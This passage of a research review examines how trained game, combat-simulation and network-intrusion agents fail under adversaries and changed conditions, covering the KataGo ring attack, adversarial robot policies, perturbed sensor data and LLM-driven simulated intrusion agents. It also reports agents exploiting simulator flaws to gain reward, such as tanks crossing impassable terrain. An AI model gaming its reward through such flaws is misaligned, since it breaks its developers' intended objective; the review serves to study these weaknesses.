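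They repeated the attack against the patched program and obtained a different adversary, which also worked with the patch removed:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo plays much better than the best humans with 4,096 visits. The adversary's result at that setting implies that KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.946 if both sides play each colour equally often, on a scale where 1 means losing every game. More search helped KataGo, but ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

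The adversary wins by capturing a ring of KataGo's stones. It first establishes a group, which KataGo surrounds with a large circle of connected stones. The adversary then gradually closes in on the circle from outside. KataGo could save its stones by capturing the group inside, a simple task for an amateur, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late. For most of the game, its value output typically puts its chance of winning above 99 per cent. This estimate often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

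The adversary is otherwise a poor player. Amateurs beat it, it beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, forming a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors. Some researchers had argued that such cycles should become rarer in games like Go as players get stronger.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. On a public Go server, Pelrine won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by other people. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. The attack also worked by hand against Leela Zero, another superhuman program, set to 100,000 visits per move. The adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero. The human version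 worked better against Leela Zero, presumably because Pelrine understood the idea and could adapt it.

### Defences against the ring attack

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's self-play games from positions with such rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They trained new adversaries against each defended program, usually by continuing to train an earlier adversary. The table gives KataGo's visits per move and the share of games the new adversary won. It also gives the compute used to train the adversary, including all its earlier training, as a percentage of the compute used to train the program it attacked.

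| Defence | Adversary | Visits | Training cost | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year of training on ring positions | Ring attack | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| The same | Ring attack | 65,536 | 13% | 27% |
| The same | "Gift" attack | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| 1.4 years of training, with more positions | Larger ring | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| The same | Larger ring | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring around a small group | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
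| The same | Ring around a small group | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| The same | "Atari" attack | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| A transformer network | Ring attack | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

Training on ring positions largely stopped the attacks it included. In February 2024, Wu added positions from the two adversaries that had beaten the December 2023 network. By May, one adversary's win rate had dropped from 65 to 3 per cent at 4,096 visits. The other, the "gift" attack, had gone from winning 91 per cent of its games to winning none of 200. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of the rule against repeating a position. The researchers then trained an older adversary for another 293 GPU-days, less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo by then. It learned to build a larger, more oblong ring and won most of its games again.

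For the nine-round defence, the researchers alternated between training an adversary to beat the program and training the program to beat that adversary. In each defensive round, the program played 18 per cent of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. It learned to win more than 95 per cent of games against each adversary, but a further adversary still beat it. The attacks differed mainly in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. People found these differences subtle and the variations no harder to deal with, but the program had to learn almost every one afresh. The defence also made the program weaker at ordinary Go, and the original network won 66 per cent of games against it.

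Wu had suggested that the weakness came from KataGo's type of network. A convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer, so it might learn a local rule for judging a group's safety that fails for large groups. Tseng and colleagues replaced it with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, and trained it entirely by self-play. Their program reached the level of top human players but lost 78 per cent of games to an adversary adapted to it. The table's figure for training compute is high partly because the transformer had trained only briefly. At 512 visits, the transformer also lost 2.5 per cent of games to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu confirmed that the transformer attack and the "atari" attack both still rely on rings.

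Having largely ruled out the network type, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, although they leave open that deep learning in general is at fault. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, provide some evidence against blaming self-play alone. They trained two networks on a million human games, one purely convolutional and one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games by the original adversary, the attack's measured chance of success was 70 per cent against the first and 24 per cent against the second. The convolutional network was vulnerable without any self-play, perhaps because large rings are also rare in human games. The mixed design clearly helped on this fixed set of games, but Tseng and colleagues' experiments show that resisting known attacks is much easier than resisting new ones.

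KataGo has kept training since then, and in May 2024 it moved to a larger network that Tseng and colleagues did not attack. Reports from 2026 suggest that the weakness remains. A Chinese news item, 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), quotes Ke Jie, an eight-time world champion, as saying in August that people can now beat the best programs by playing as if they were stupid. According to Ke, disorderly moves lead the program on until its play collapses, and this works even when the program has a nine-stone handicap in its favor. This matches Pelrine's result, but Ke was speaking in a livestream, and the item gives no game records or version numbers.

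KataGo is harder to beat with ordinary play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 (观察者网, *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*, 2026). Shin won the deciding game with solid, cautious moves, but he had a two-stone head start and five hours of thinking time against the program's 20 seconds per move. Most observers had still expected him to lose. Pelrine, by contrast, beat a KataGo bot after giving it a nine-stone head start.

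### The victim's internal activations

Gleave and colleagues had found the same kind of weakness three years earlier in contests between simulated robots. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to get past a humanoid blocker to a finish line. The victims had trained by self-play against older versions of their opponents for at least 680 million steps. The adversaries trained for only 20 million steps and could influence what the victim perceived only by moving their own bodies.

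The normal blocker stopped the runner in 47 per cent of games, while the adversary stopped it in 86 per cent without standing up. The adversary fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner then fell over without being touched. To test whether seeing the adversary caused this, the researchers replaced the runner's information about its opponent's position with a fixed, typical value. With this change, the runner lost to the normal blocker more often, in 78 per cent of games, but beat the adversary in 99 per cent.

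An unfamiliar opponent wasn't enough to cause the failure. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp were also unlike anything in training, yet they won less than 1 per cent of games. In a penalty shoot-out, however, random or limp opponents won 30 to 50 per cent of games against some victims. In sumo wrestling, the adversaries could only kneel in the ring, because falling means losing. One victim fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle the adversary, but two others coped better.

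To see what happened inside the victims, the researchers recorded the activations of the policy network, the numbers its internal units produce at each step. They collected 128 of these per step over 20,000 steps against a normal opponent and fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the usual activations as a set of overlapping clusters:

$$p(h) = \sum_{k=1}^{20} w_k\, \mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k).$$

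Here $h$ is the list of 128 activations, and each cluster has a centre $\mu_k$, a spread $\Sigma_k$ and a weight $w_k$. A low $p(h)$ means the network is in a state it rarely entered against the normal opponent. Games against the adversary produced the lowest values.

This suggests a simple detector with $-\log p(h)$ as its novelty score. It would need only the victim's own activations, with no examples of attacks. But random opponents produced activations almost as improbable as the adversary's, and in the running game they were harmless, so the score measures unfamiliarity rather than danger. Other normal opponents mostly produced activations with ordinary probabilities under the model, but in sumo wrestling between humanoids their activations were as improbable as those caused by random play. A detector with a threshold low enough to catch the adversary there would also raise false alarms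 about legitimate new opponents. Gleave and colleagues compared averages and didn't build an alarm, so they reported neither a false positive rate nor a detection delay. They also didn't test whether an attacker who could query such a detector could train an adversary to keep its score low.

In Go, the obvious warning signs come too late. The reward arrives at the end of the game, and the program's estimate of its winning chances often falls only one move before the decisive capture. Signs of the weakness appear earlier in the network's activations. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one with a gap in it. A few groups of units in the 26th layer of KataGo's network responded very differently to the two positions, although the layer before showed little difference. Training on ring positions changed the same units. However,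 the researchers knew about the rings beforehand, whereas a detector has to catch weaknesses that nobody has identified yet.

As in Go, robots retrained against one adversary could still be beaten by a new one. After practising against the first adversary, the runner lost only about 10 per cent of games to it, but a new adversary won at least as often as the first had before the retraining. The new adversary won by tripping the runner instead of confusing it, which Gleave and colleagues took as a sign that repeated retraining might eventually remove the stranger failures. A runner that practised only against the adversary also forgot how to play against the normal blocker, but training against both opponents largely prevented this.

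### Worst cases and ordinary opponents

These adversaries come from a deliberate search for the worst possible opponent, so their win rates may be poor evidence of how an agent will fare against anyone else. People had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the ring weakness before them. Other self-play agents have also done well against large numbers of people. OpenAI Five, which plays the team game Dota 2, beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in April 2019. OpenAI then opened it to the public for a few days, and it won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that stayed at the top of an online strategy game's public ranking for two months.

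These records show that an unprepared opponent is unlikely to find a serious weakness by chance. If opponent $o$ appears with probability $q(o)$ and beats the agent with probability $L(o)$, the agent's average loss rate is $\sum_o q(o)L(o)$, which stays small as long as dangerous opponents are rare. But in a contest, $q$ depends on what opponents have learned, because they look for play with a high $L(o)$ and use it again once they find it. A frozen agent responds the same way each time. After Wang and colleagues published the ring attack, other players used it against several leading Go programs. Even in OpenAI Five's public games, the 42 defeats came from only 29 teams, so some teams won more than once.

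A skilled person can sometimes find a weakness without training an adversary. In December 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat the professional player MaNa 5–0 at StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies. In a live rematch on 24 January 2019, MaNa repeatedly flew a few units to the edge of AlphaStar's base and withdrew them. AlphaStar kept turning its whole army back to respond, which gave MaNa time to build a stronger army and win. The two matches aren't directly comparable, because the January version was new, had trained for only a week and had to move its view around the map as people do. But AlphaStar had trained against a league of different agents, a method that Wang and colleagues list as possibly more robust than plain self-play.

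Tests with random disturbances can also understate what an opponent might do on purpose. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studies self-play agents that lose some of their actions during a game. In Leduc poker, a small card game common in research, an adversary that chose which actions to remove had 2.2 times the effect of random removal in a version with 50 states, and 4.8 times the effect in a version with 5,531.

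The objection still has force where attackers have limited resources, because a defence can increase the computation needed to find a weakness without removing it. The "atari" adversary took 1,401 GPU-days and won only 4 per cent of games at 4,096 visits against the program that had gone through nine rounds of defence. The adversary that won 59 per cent at that setting took 7,337 GPU-days over its whole history, more than three times as much as the original ring attack. That figure is only an upper limit on the computation needed, since a better search method might find a successful attack with less.

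## Combat-simulation agents when the scenario or the enemy changes

A combat simulation plays out a military engagement by moving units across a map, determining which units can see and hit each other, and counting the losses. The terrain, the units, the quality of their information and the enemy's plan can all change between scenarios. In Go, by contrast, the board and the rules stay the same, so an opponent can surprise a program only with its moves.

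Armed forces use combat simulations for training and analysis, and to support wargames. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) defines a wargame as a largely manual strategy game that simulates an armed conflict between two or more sides. Officers play wargames to learn and to try out plans. By convention, blue is the friendly side and red is the enemy.

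Trained agents could play either side. *Training Intelligent Red Team Agents Via Reinforcement Deep Learning* (Ballard, 2022) aims to train a red agent to beat blue's current strategy, which would let planners check whether another strategy does better. A blue agent could suggest plans to a commander's staff, who have time before a battle to consider only a limited number and can test each one against only a few possible enemy plans (Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues, 2023, *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*). When soldiers train, learned opponents might be less predictable than the scripted ones they practise against now. Black and Darken (2024), in *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming*, expect machine learning to be key to superhuman performance in wargaming one day.

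Earlier planning software used hand-written rules and formulas. Goecks and colleagues describe how each new weapon or tactic then required long and expensive reprogramming. An agent that learns from simulated battles would avoid much of this work, but only if it can cope with something new or learn it quickly. This is especially important for a red agent. If planners use it to compare blue strategies, each new strategy they try will be one it didn't train against.

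Agents have done well in the scenarios they trained on. Goecks and colleagues trained an agent to command the blue side in TigerClaw, a scenario in which blue's armoured force must cross a dry riverbed and defeat the red defenders on the far side. They compared it with a commander that follows rules written by military experts, using the military planning simulator OpSim. In 100 test battles, blue lost an average of 0.4 units under the trained agent, compared with about 4 under the rule-based commander, while red's average losses rose from 5.4 to 8.4. The agent attacked only with its most heavily armed units and kept the vulnerable ones out of the fight. But these battles used the same scenario as the training, so they don't show whether the agent could command a different force or on different ground.

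Combat-simulation agents can fail in four ways when conditions change. Their tactics may suit only one map or mix of forces, they may depend on clean sensor data, or a changed enemy may exploit their habits. Their tactics may also rely on a simulator error and stop working once it is fixed. An agent that never learned its training scenario will also do badly, but not because conditions changed.

To tell these cases apart, researchers need to measure how well the agent does before the change, how well it does afterwards, and how well a new agent does after training under the changed conditions. If the original agent does well before the change and badly after it, that shows the change caused the drop in performance. The new agent's results show whether the changed scenario can be learned at all. Delfosse and colleagues trained new agents to check their Atari variations in this way.

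### A red team whose opponent changes its strategy

Ballard's study, from the US Naval Postgraduate School, used an open map of 10 by 10 or 15 by 15 hexagons. Each side had two or five identical units, and the two sides started at opposite ends. A unit could move to a neighbouring hexagon, stay where it was or attack an enemy in range. Each unit began with a strength of 150, and each attack did damage equal to a tenth of the attacker's remaining strength, so a fresh unit did 15 points of damage. In some runs, the program multiplied the damage by a random number between 0 and 1.

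The experiment had three stages. Blue first trained against a red team that stood still. Ballard then fixed blue's policy and trained red to beat it. Finally, Ballard changed blue's strategy by mixing in random moves, and the trained red team fought 100 battles against this altered opponent. If $\pi_{\text{blue}}$ is the policy blue had learned and $n$ is the number of moves available, the altered policy was

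$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{blue}}(a \mid s) + \frac{\alpha}{n},$$

with $\alpha$ set to 0.25 or 0.75. Blue's units thus moved at random either a quarter or three quarters of the time.

Ballard carried out 304 runs with different maps, team sizes and training settings. The training methods were PPO, its predecessor TRPO, and a basic method that Ballard calls vanilla policy gradient. Red won a battle only if it destroyed every blue unit.

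| Training method | Runs | Red's average win rate | Runs in which red won no battles |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 120 | 41% | 59 |
| PPO | 92 | 30% | 57 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 92 | 22% | 64 |
| All | 304 | 32% | 180 |

Ballard takes the many zeros to mean that neither side destroyed the other. Red's units couldn't share the enemy's location, so they may have spent much of their time wandering around the map.

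Ballard concludes that red was fairly resistant to changes in blue's strategy. Across all runs, the correlation between $\alpha$ and red's win rate was −0.01, so red won about as often against the mostly random blue team as against the mostly trained one. However, Ballard measured red's win rate only after the change, and the correlation would also be close to zero if the win rate had fallen sharply at $\alpha = 0.25$ and stayed at that level at $\alpha = 0.75$. The comparison of training methods has the same weakness. TRPO's lead over the vanilla method is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.004), but its red teams may have been better before blue's strategy changed.

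PPO is the exception in Ballard's account, but the evidence that it copes worse with a changed enemy is weak. A regression, which estimates the effect of each setting while allowing for the others, gave $\alpha$ a coefficient of −0.73 for PPO, which Ballard describes as too large an effect to overlook. However, the regression estimated 45 effects from 92 runs. One would also expect its intercept to be close to the average win rate, as it is in Ballard's regression for all three methods together (0.31 and 0.32). For PPO the intercept is −0.18, although its red teams won 30 per cent of their battles on average. The plain correlation between $\alpha$ and PPO's win rate was slightly positive, at 0.04.

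Ballard also concludes that red was highly sensitive to changes in the simulation environment, but the results show only that some scenarios were harder for red than others. The number of blue units had a correlation of −0.70 with red's win rate, which implies that red won roughly 60 per cent of battles against two blue units and almost none against five. Each run kept the same map and team sizes throughout, so no red team faced a map or force size that it hadn't trained with.

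Random moves are also a mild test of how an agent handles a changed enemy, since a real opponent would change its strategy to win. In the simulated robot contests of Gleave and colleagues, a runner that fell over in front of a trained adversary had little trouble with blockers that moved at random. Another reason for caution is that Ballard trained red against a single frozen opponent. Like the adversary that beat KataGo, red could be good at beating that opponent and bad at fighting in general. For now, the clearest evidence that a changed enemy can exploit a trained agent comes from Go and simulated robots, not from combat simulations.

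### Tactics tied to one map or force mix

Asher, Basak and colleagues (2022), at the US Army Research Laboratory, reviewed reinforcement-learning methods for teams of military robots. They write that current methods don't handle goals, capabilities or teams that differ from those in training. One reason is that most simulations keep a team's members and abilities fixed, so the agents have no experience of losing a teammate or gaining a new weapon. The review gives an assessment of the field rather than a measurement, but a smaller experiment on terrain provides some measurements.

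Aris, Ustun and Kumar (2022), in *Learning to Take Cover on Geo-Specific Terrains via Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to hide from a stationary opponent. The agents trained in three-dimensional models built from drone images of the University of Southern California (USC) campus and Catalina Island. An agent succeeded if, within 5,000 steps, it either reached a place where more than 88 per cent of the sampled points on its body were out of the opponent's sight or got far enough away. It received the opponent's relative position, the lengths of a set of rays spreading out from its own position, and what each ray hit, rather than an image.

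One agent trained in 192 areas of the campus and another in 152 areas of the island. The researchers then tested both in areas neither had seen. They also retrained each agent on the other terrain and tested a person who could see only the rays. The table shows how often each succeeded and the median number of steps.

| Training | New areas on the campus | New areas on the island |
|---|---|---|
| Campus | 83%, 932 steps | 80%, 2,294 steps |
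| Island | 72%, 1,481 steps | 91%, 819 steps |
| Campus, then island | 71%, 1,093 steps | 99%, 648 steps |
| Island, then campus | 82%, 895 steps | 56%, 3,396 steps |
| Person seeing only rays | 97%, 715 steps | 100%, 536 steps |

The campus agent did almost as well in new areas of familiar terrain, succeeding 83 per cent of the time, as in its training areas, where it succeeded 84 per cent of the time. On the unfamiliar terrain, each agent's success rate was 11 percentage points below that of the agent trained there, and the campus agent took almost three times as long on the island. This drop is clear but smaller than the collapses seen in some Atari games. The ray measurements may have helped, because they describe the surroundings from the agent's own position, much like the relative coordinates that made Atari agents more robust. However, the opponent never moved, and the island test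 had only 15 areas.

Retraining the island agent on the campus solved the immediate problem, but its success rate in new island areas then fell from 91 to 56 per cent. Aris and colleagues suggest training on both terrains to reduce this forgetting. Retraining also saved time only for the campus agent, which adapted to the island in about half the steps a new agent needed. The island agent took longer to learn the campus than a new agent did. The researchers suspect that the island was the easier terrain and that earlier training helps only when the next terrain is no harder.

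The choice of training areas mattered as well as their number. In one training run, results on new campus areas showed no noticeable improvement after 16 training areas. The researchers then trained four agents on one set of 16 areas and four on another. Their median times averaged 1,470 steps for the first set and 3,140 for the second.

Two other military studies report encouraging results. Cannon and Goericke (2021), in *Using Convolution Neural Networks to Develop Robust Combat Behaviors Through Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in small battles, such as two units against one. They used different maps for training and evaluation in one scenario, and moved an urban area between five maps in another. They report optimal or near-optimal play overall. Rinuado, Leonard and Morey (2024), working at the US Army's Engineer Research and Development Center, trained agents for a naval wargame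 in *Artificial intelligence (AI)–enabled wargaming agent training* and judged their performance acceptable in other scenarios. These results suggest that agents don't always learn narrow tactics, but judging performance "acceptable" is a looser test than measuring how far it fell from the original scenario.

More recent work doesn't always include a transfer test. *From Rules to Reasoning*, a 2026 symposium paper by Straford, Reliford and Milligan, describes teams of three drones that play capture the flag on a grid. Each episode places 15 obstacles at random and varies the drones' starting positions, so the agents can't succeed by memorising a route. Agents with a memory of earlier steps did better than agents following fixed rules. But the paper reports no separate test with a larger grid, a different number of drones or a longer weapon range. Like the CoinRun agents, drones that cope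 with reshuffled obstacles may still depend on something the simulation never varies.

### Dependence on clean sensor data

Dabholkar and colleagues tested what happens when the battle stays the same but the information about it is wrong. They used a version of the strategy game StarCraft II in which Army researchers had given the units military symbols and rescaled their speeds, weapon ranges and damage. The two scenarios were TigerClaw and a battle in which blue defended Fort Irwin, an Army training base, against an advancing red force. Red followed a fixed policy in both.

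At each step, the blue commander received a picture of the map and 287 numbers describing the units and the state of the game. It controlled five groups: aircraft, tanks, infantry, mortars and scouts. It could leave a group alone or send it to attack one of nine areas of the map. In both scenarios, it earned 10 points for each red unit destroyed and lost 10 for each blue unit destroyed. In TigerClaw, it also earned 10 points for each unit that crossed the riverbed and lost 10 for each that retreated.

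The researchers trained commanders on accurate information, using PPO or an older method, A3C. They then simulated an enemy who had gained access to the sensor data and could alter it slightly before it reached the commander. The enemy had full knowledge of the commander's network and chose changes that would push the network away from its preferred action. In this report's terms, these changes are an observation novelty, although an unusual one, because the enemy keeps them small to avoid detection.

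The team ran 100 battles for each setting. Even very small changes to the data sharply reduced the median reward in most cases. In an undisturbed TigerClaw battle, the PPO commander attacked early and destroyed most of the red force within 100 steps. With altered data, it sent units to places with no red troops, or moved them back and forth around one spot. Its aircraft, which the researchers considered crucial to winning, ended with 2 per cent of their health on average, while red's aircraft kept 77 per cent.

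At Fort Irwin the failure was less obvious, and blue's losses alone would have shown little of it. The commander normally pursued the attackers, but with altered data it retreated towards the bottom of the map. Its units often avoided the battle altogether, so blue's casualties rose only slightly. But red kept far more of its strength, and the share of battles that blue ended in better health than red dropped sharply.

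The A3C commander in TigerClaw was an exception. Altered data lowered its reward much less, but it was also a weaker commander before the data was altered. To test whether the training method explained its resistance, the team stopped training a PPO agent after 1 million steps instead of about 40 million, when its reward was similar to the A3C commander's. This agent was also resistant. In a sample of battles, the altered data hardly changed either agent's actions. This is probably because a poorly trained commander makes less use of its information, so false information does it less harm. If so, developers can't gain useful robustness just by stopping training early.

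Altering the map picture alone hurt performance about as much as altering both inputs, at least when the changes were small. The picture, which shows where the terrain and troops are, is much larger than the other input. This suggests that the picture most needs protection, although Dabholkar and colleagues based that conclusion only on the well-trained agents.

These battles show what a well-informed attacker could do, but they don't show the effect of ordinary sensor noise, because a faulty sensor doesn't select the errors that matter most to a particular network. The researchers also sampled 10,000 random disturbances around a single observation, and found that these affected the fully trained PPO commander's output more than that of the weaker agents. Random noise might therefore cause problems too, but the study gives no battle results for it. Dabholkar and colleagues call for training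 methods that make agents more robust and for detectors that could run alongside existing agents. Such a detector would have to detect changes that an enemy has deliberately made small.

### Tactics that exploit the simulator

An agent can also learn to exploit errors in its simulator. In early experiments, Goecks and colleagues found that their agent had discovered a flaw that let armoured vehicles cross impassable terrain. The problem did not show up in the agent's reward, because the shortcut worked in the simulator. The researchers note that people often discover such behaviour only when they examine what a trained agent does.

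Training tends to find errors of this kind because it rewards whatever works in the software. Let $J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)$ be a policy's expected return in the simulator and $J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$ its expected return under the conditions that the simulator is supposed to represent. Then

$$J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) = J_{\text{real}}(\pi) + b(\pi),$$

where $b(\pi)$ is the simulator's error for that policy. Suppose that crossing a river by the bridge is worth 60 points both in the simulator and in reality. Driving straight through deep water is worth 80 in the simulator, because of a flaw, but 0 in reality. Training favours the water, for which $b$ is 80.

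People playing the same scenario might never try to drive a tank through deep water, but a learning agent tries many actions that look pointless. In the StarCraft II set-up of Goecks and colleagues, agents fought about 12,800 battles a day and needed at least five days of training. Goecks and colleagues suggest using this repeated trial and error to find and repair faults in simulators.

If an agent has learned to send tanks across a river because of a simulator flaw, its plan fails when someone fixes the flaw or moves the plan to a more accurate simulator. The river now stops the tanks, which is a dynamics novelty for the agent even though the real terrain was never passable. A detector trained on the flawed simulator would treat the crossing as normal. It could raise an alarm only after the change, when the tanks failed to reach the other side.

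Some unwanted tactics come from the reward and can appear even in a completely accurate simulator. Goecks and colleagues found that agents would sacrifice units for a higher total reward, which a human commander might not accept. The researchers subtracted points for lost units, but found it hard to balance this penalty against the other goals.

To prevent narrow tactics, they recommend varying the terrain, the units and the units' locations during training, but do not specify how much variety is enough. They also recommend regular tests against other commanders and visual tools for inspecting what the agent has learned. Inspection is particularly useful for finding loopholes, because a test in the same faulty simulator will reward the agent for exploiting them again.

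### Failing to learn a large scenario

Sometimes an agent does badly even when conditions haven't changed, because it never learned its original task. This is likely in large combat simulations, where the number of possible choices grows quickly. In Ballard's example, four units with four possible actions each have $4^4 = 256$ joint actions, while ten units with ten actions each have $10^{10}$, or ten billion. Black and Darken (2024) note that detailed terrain and varying starting positions make learning harder still, and that the training time needed to reach a given level of performance often grows exponentially.

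Black's doctoral dissertation at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024), tested several ways to make such scenarios manageable. One gave each unit a simplified view centred on its own position, with less weight on distant parts of the map. Agents with this view did better than those that received the whole map. Another used a learned agent for high-level decisions and fixed scripts for the details, which also improved performance. The most ambitious approach divided command among learned agents at several levels, as in a military hierarchy, but it didn't improve performance in the first tests.

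In a smaller example, the undergraduate thesis *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Model Realistic Enemy Behavior for Advancing Tactical Training*, Liles (2025) trained agents to evade a soldier searching a building. In a single room, they reached 75 per cent of the best possible performance. With several rooms, the same training method failed, and the average reward stayed at −0.24. Liles describes this as brittle generalisation, but the agents did badly during the multi-room training itself, so the result shows that the method couldn't solve the harder task rather than that a competent agent failed when its surroundings changed.

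A novelty detector can't help an agent that performs badly even in its training conditions. The developers can already see the problem in the training reward, and to fix it they need a simpler task, a better learning method or more computation.

Training an agent on more maps, force mixes and starting positions helps protect it against narrow tactics, but can also make its task harder to learn because it has more situations to master. Even the maze agents of Cobbe and colleagues needed a very large number of training levels, and a maze is far simpler than a battle between two armies. Alternatively, an agent can plan with an explicit model of the simulation and repair that model after a change, instead of training for every possible change in advance.

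## Trained agents and language-model agents in a network game with changed addresses

Designers can also prepare an agent for change by describing its surroundings in terms that the change doesn't affect, or they can replace the trained policy with a language model, which has learned about many situations from text. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (Ondřej, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared both approaches with conventional reinforcement learning in NetSecGame, a simulated company network. Only the machines' addresses changed.

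An IP address is a number that identifies a machine on a network. Companies routinely reassign these addresses without changing what the machines do. The simulated company has two local networks of five machines each, with limits on which machines can reach one another. The agent plays an intruder that starts on a random machine in one local network and must find a data item in the other and move it to a computer outside. It has five types of action, of which three search for information, one takes control of a machine and one moves data. It sees only what it has discovered so far.

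The agent earns 100 points for winning, and loses 1 point for each step and 10 for each failed action. The game ends after 100 steps if the agent hasn't won. The game is small compared with a real company's network, but it has about $3^{11} \times 2^{42}$, or $7.8 \times 10^{17}$, states, because each of 11 machines can be unknown, known or under the agent's control, and 42 other facts can be true or false.

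The researchers made six versions of the network that differed only in their addresses. Agents were trained on five and tested on the sixth. The new addresses are an observation novelty, but they also rename the actions, because each action specifies the address of its target.

### Three families of agents

The conventional agents were a DQN and a DDQN, a refinement that reduces the DQN's tendency to overestimate returns. The DQN received 12 numbers for each possible action, such as how many services the target machine offers and whether the agent already controls it, but no addresses. The DDQN's input was a text description of everything it had discovered, including addresses. A pretrained language encoder converted this text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which the DDQN used to choose its actions.

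The second family was designed to cope with new networks. The "conceptual" agent replaced each address with a description of the machine's role, such as a machine the agent controls that offers a certain service, and learned a table of values for actions on these descriptions. After the agent chose an action, a translation step picked a real machine that fitted the description, usually at random if several did.

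Two other agents in this family used meta-learning, which searches for starting weights that a little practice can adapt to a new task. In one of the methods, MAML, practice on network $i$ moves the starting weights $\theta$ a small distance in the direction that reduces the error $L_i$:

$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_i^{\text{practice}}(\theta).$$

Training then chooses $\theta$ to make $\sum_i L_i^{\text{test}}(\theta_i')$ small, which favours good performance after practice rather than before it. Reptile, which needs less computation, moves $\theta$ towards the weights that practice produces. These two agents could play 150 practice games on the sixth network before the test, while the other agents could not learn there.

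The third family of agents used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI that had no training in the game. The ReAct agent gave it the rules, the current state in words, some example actions and the last ten actions with their results. The model wrote an analysis in response to one prompt and chose the next action in response to a second. The LLM-BERT agent also used gpt-oss-120b for the analysis, but it chose actions with smaller language models trained on records of ReAct's games on the five training networks.

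| Agent | Training games | Win rate with new addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | None | 6% |
| DQN (better of two versions) | 5,000 | 3% |
| DDQN | Until learning levelled off | 0% |
| Reptile | 100,000, plus practice | 3% |
| MAML | 100,000, plus practice | 40% |
| Conceptual | 331,000 | 66% |
| LLM-BERT | Records of ReAct's games | 52% |
| ReAct | None | 95% |

### How much performance the change cost

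A low score on the sixth network shows a novelty failure only if the agent did well on the other five. The DDQN seems to be the clearest case, because Ondřej and colleagues report that it won every game on all five training networks. However, their later analysis of its behaviour puts its win rate on a familiar network at zero. The new addresses caused a large drop in performance if the first figure is right, but little or none if the second is.

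The DQN's failure probably has little to do with addresses. Its inputs contained none, so the sixth network should have looked the same to it as the other five. The researchers compare it with DQN agents that won 25 to 35 per cent of games, but those agents had the easier task of training and being tested on a single network. The DQN that trained on all five networks won about 36 per cent of its training games, when some of its moves were random. Once the researchers froze it and removed the random moves, it did worse than random play even on a familiar network, perhaps because it got stuck without them.

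MAML used the same inputs and won 40 per cent of games on the new network, close to the 35 to 42 per cent it reached by the end of training. It had the practice games and 20 times as many training games as the DQN, and either could explain its lead. Reptile did not learn reliably even during training.

The conceptual agent gives better evidence that the description matters, because it won two thirds of its games without any practice on the new network. It still seems to have done worse than on familiar networks. Four of its five training runs stopped when it reached a 95 per cent win rate in evaluation games, although a lucky evaluation could have triggered the stop. The random choice between machines with the same description makes results vary on familiar networks as well as new ones.

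The new addresses slowed LLM-BERT down but hardly changed its win rate, which was 52.2 per cent on one training network and 51.6 per cent on the new one. Its wins took 29 steps on average instead of 13, and its average return fell from 12.5 to −6.5.

ReAct trained on none of the networks, so none was familiar to it. Its results varied substantially between the five other networks, even though only the addresses differed. The test on a single new set of addresses is therefore weak evidence of how any of these agents would do on a seventh set.

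### Why new labels can defeat a policy

Let $g$ be the operation that replaces every old address with its new one. The rules of the game stay the same under this renaming:

$$P(g(s') \mid g(s), g(a)) = P(s' \mid s, a).$$

If a policy is best for the old network, its renamed version is therefore best for the new one. An agent that treated addresses as labels would satisfy $\pi(g(a) \mid g(s)) = \pi(a \mid s)$ for every renaming $g$. An administrator does this automatically when looking for "the database server" rather than a particular address.

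Conventional training doesn't require the policy to have this property. Under five sets of addresses, an agent that has memorised five routes gets as much reward as one that has learned what each machine is for. An address can become a shortcut, like the opponent's paddle in Pong. Five sets are also very few, since CoinRun agents trained on as many as 100 levels still did much worse on new ones.

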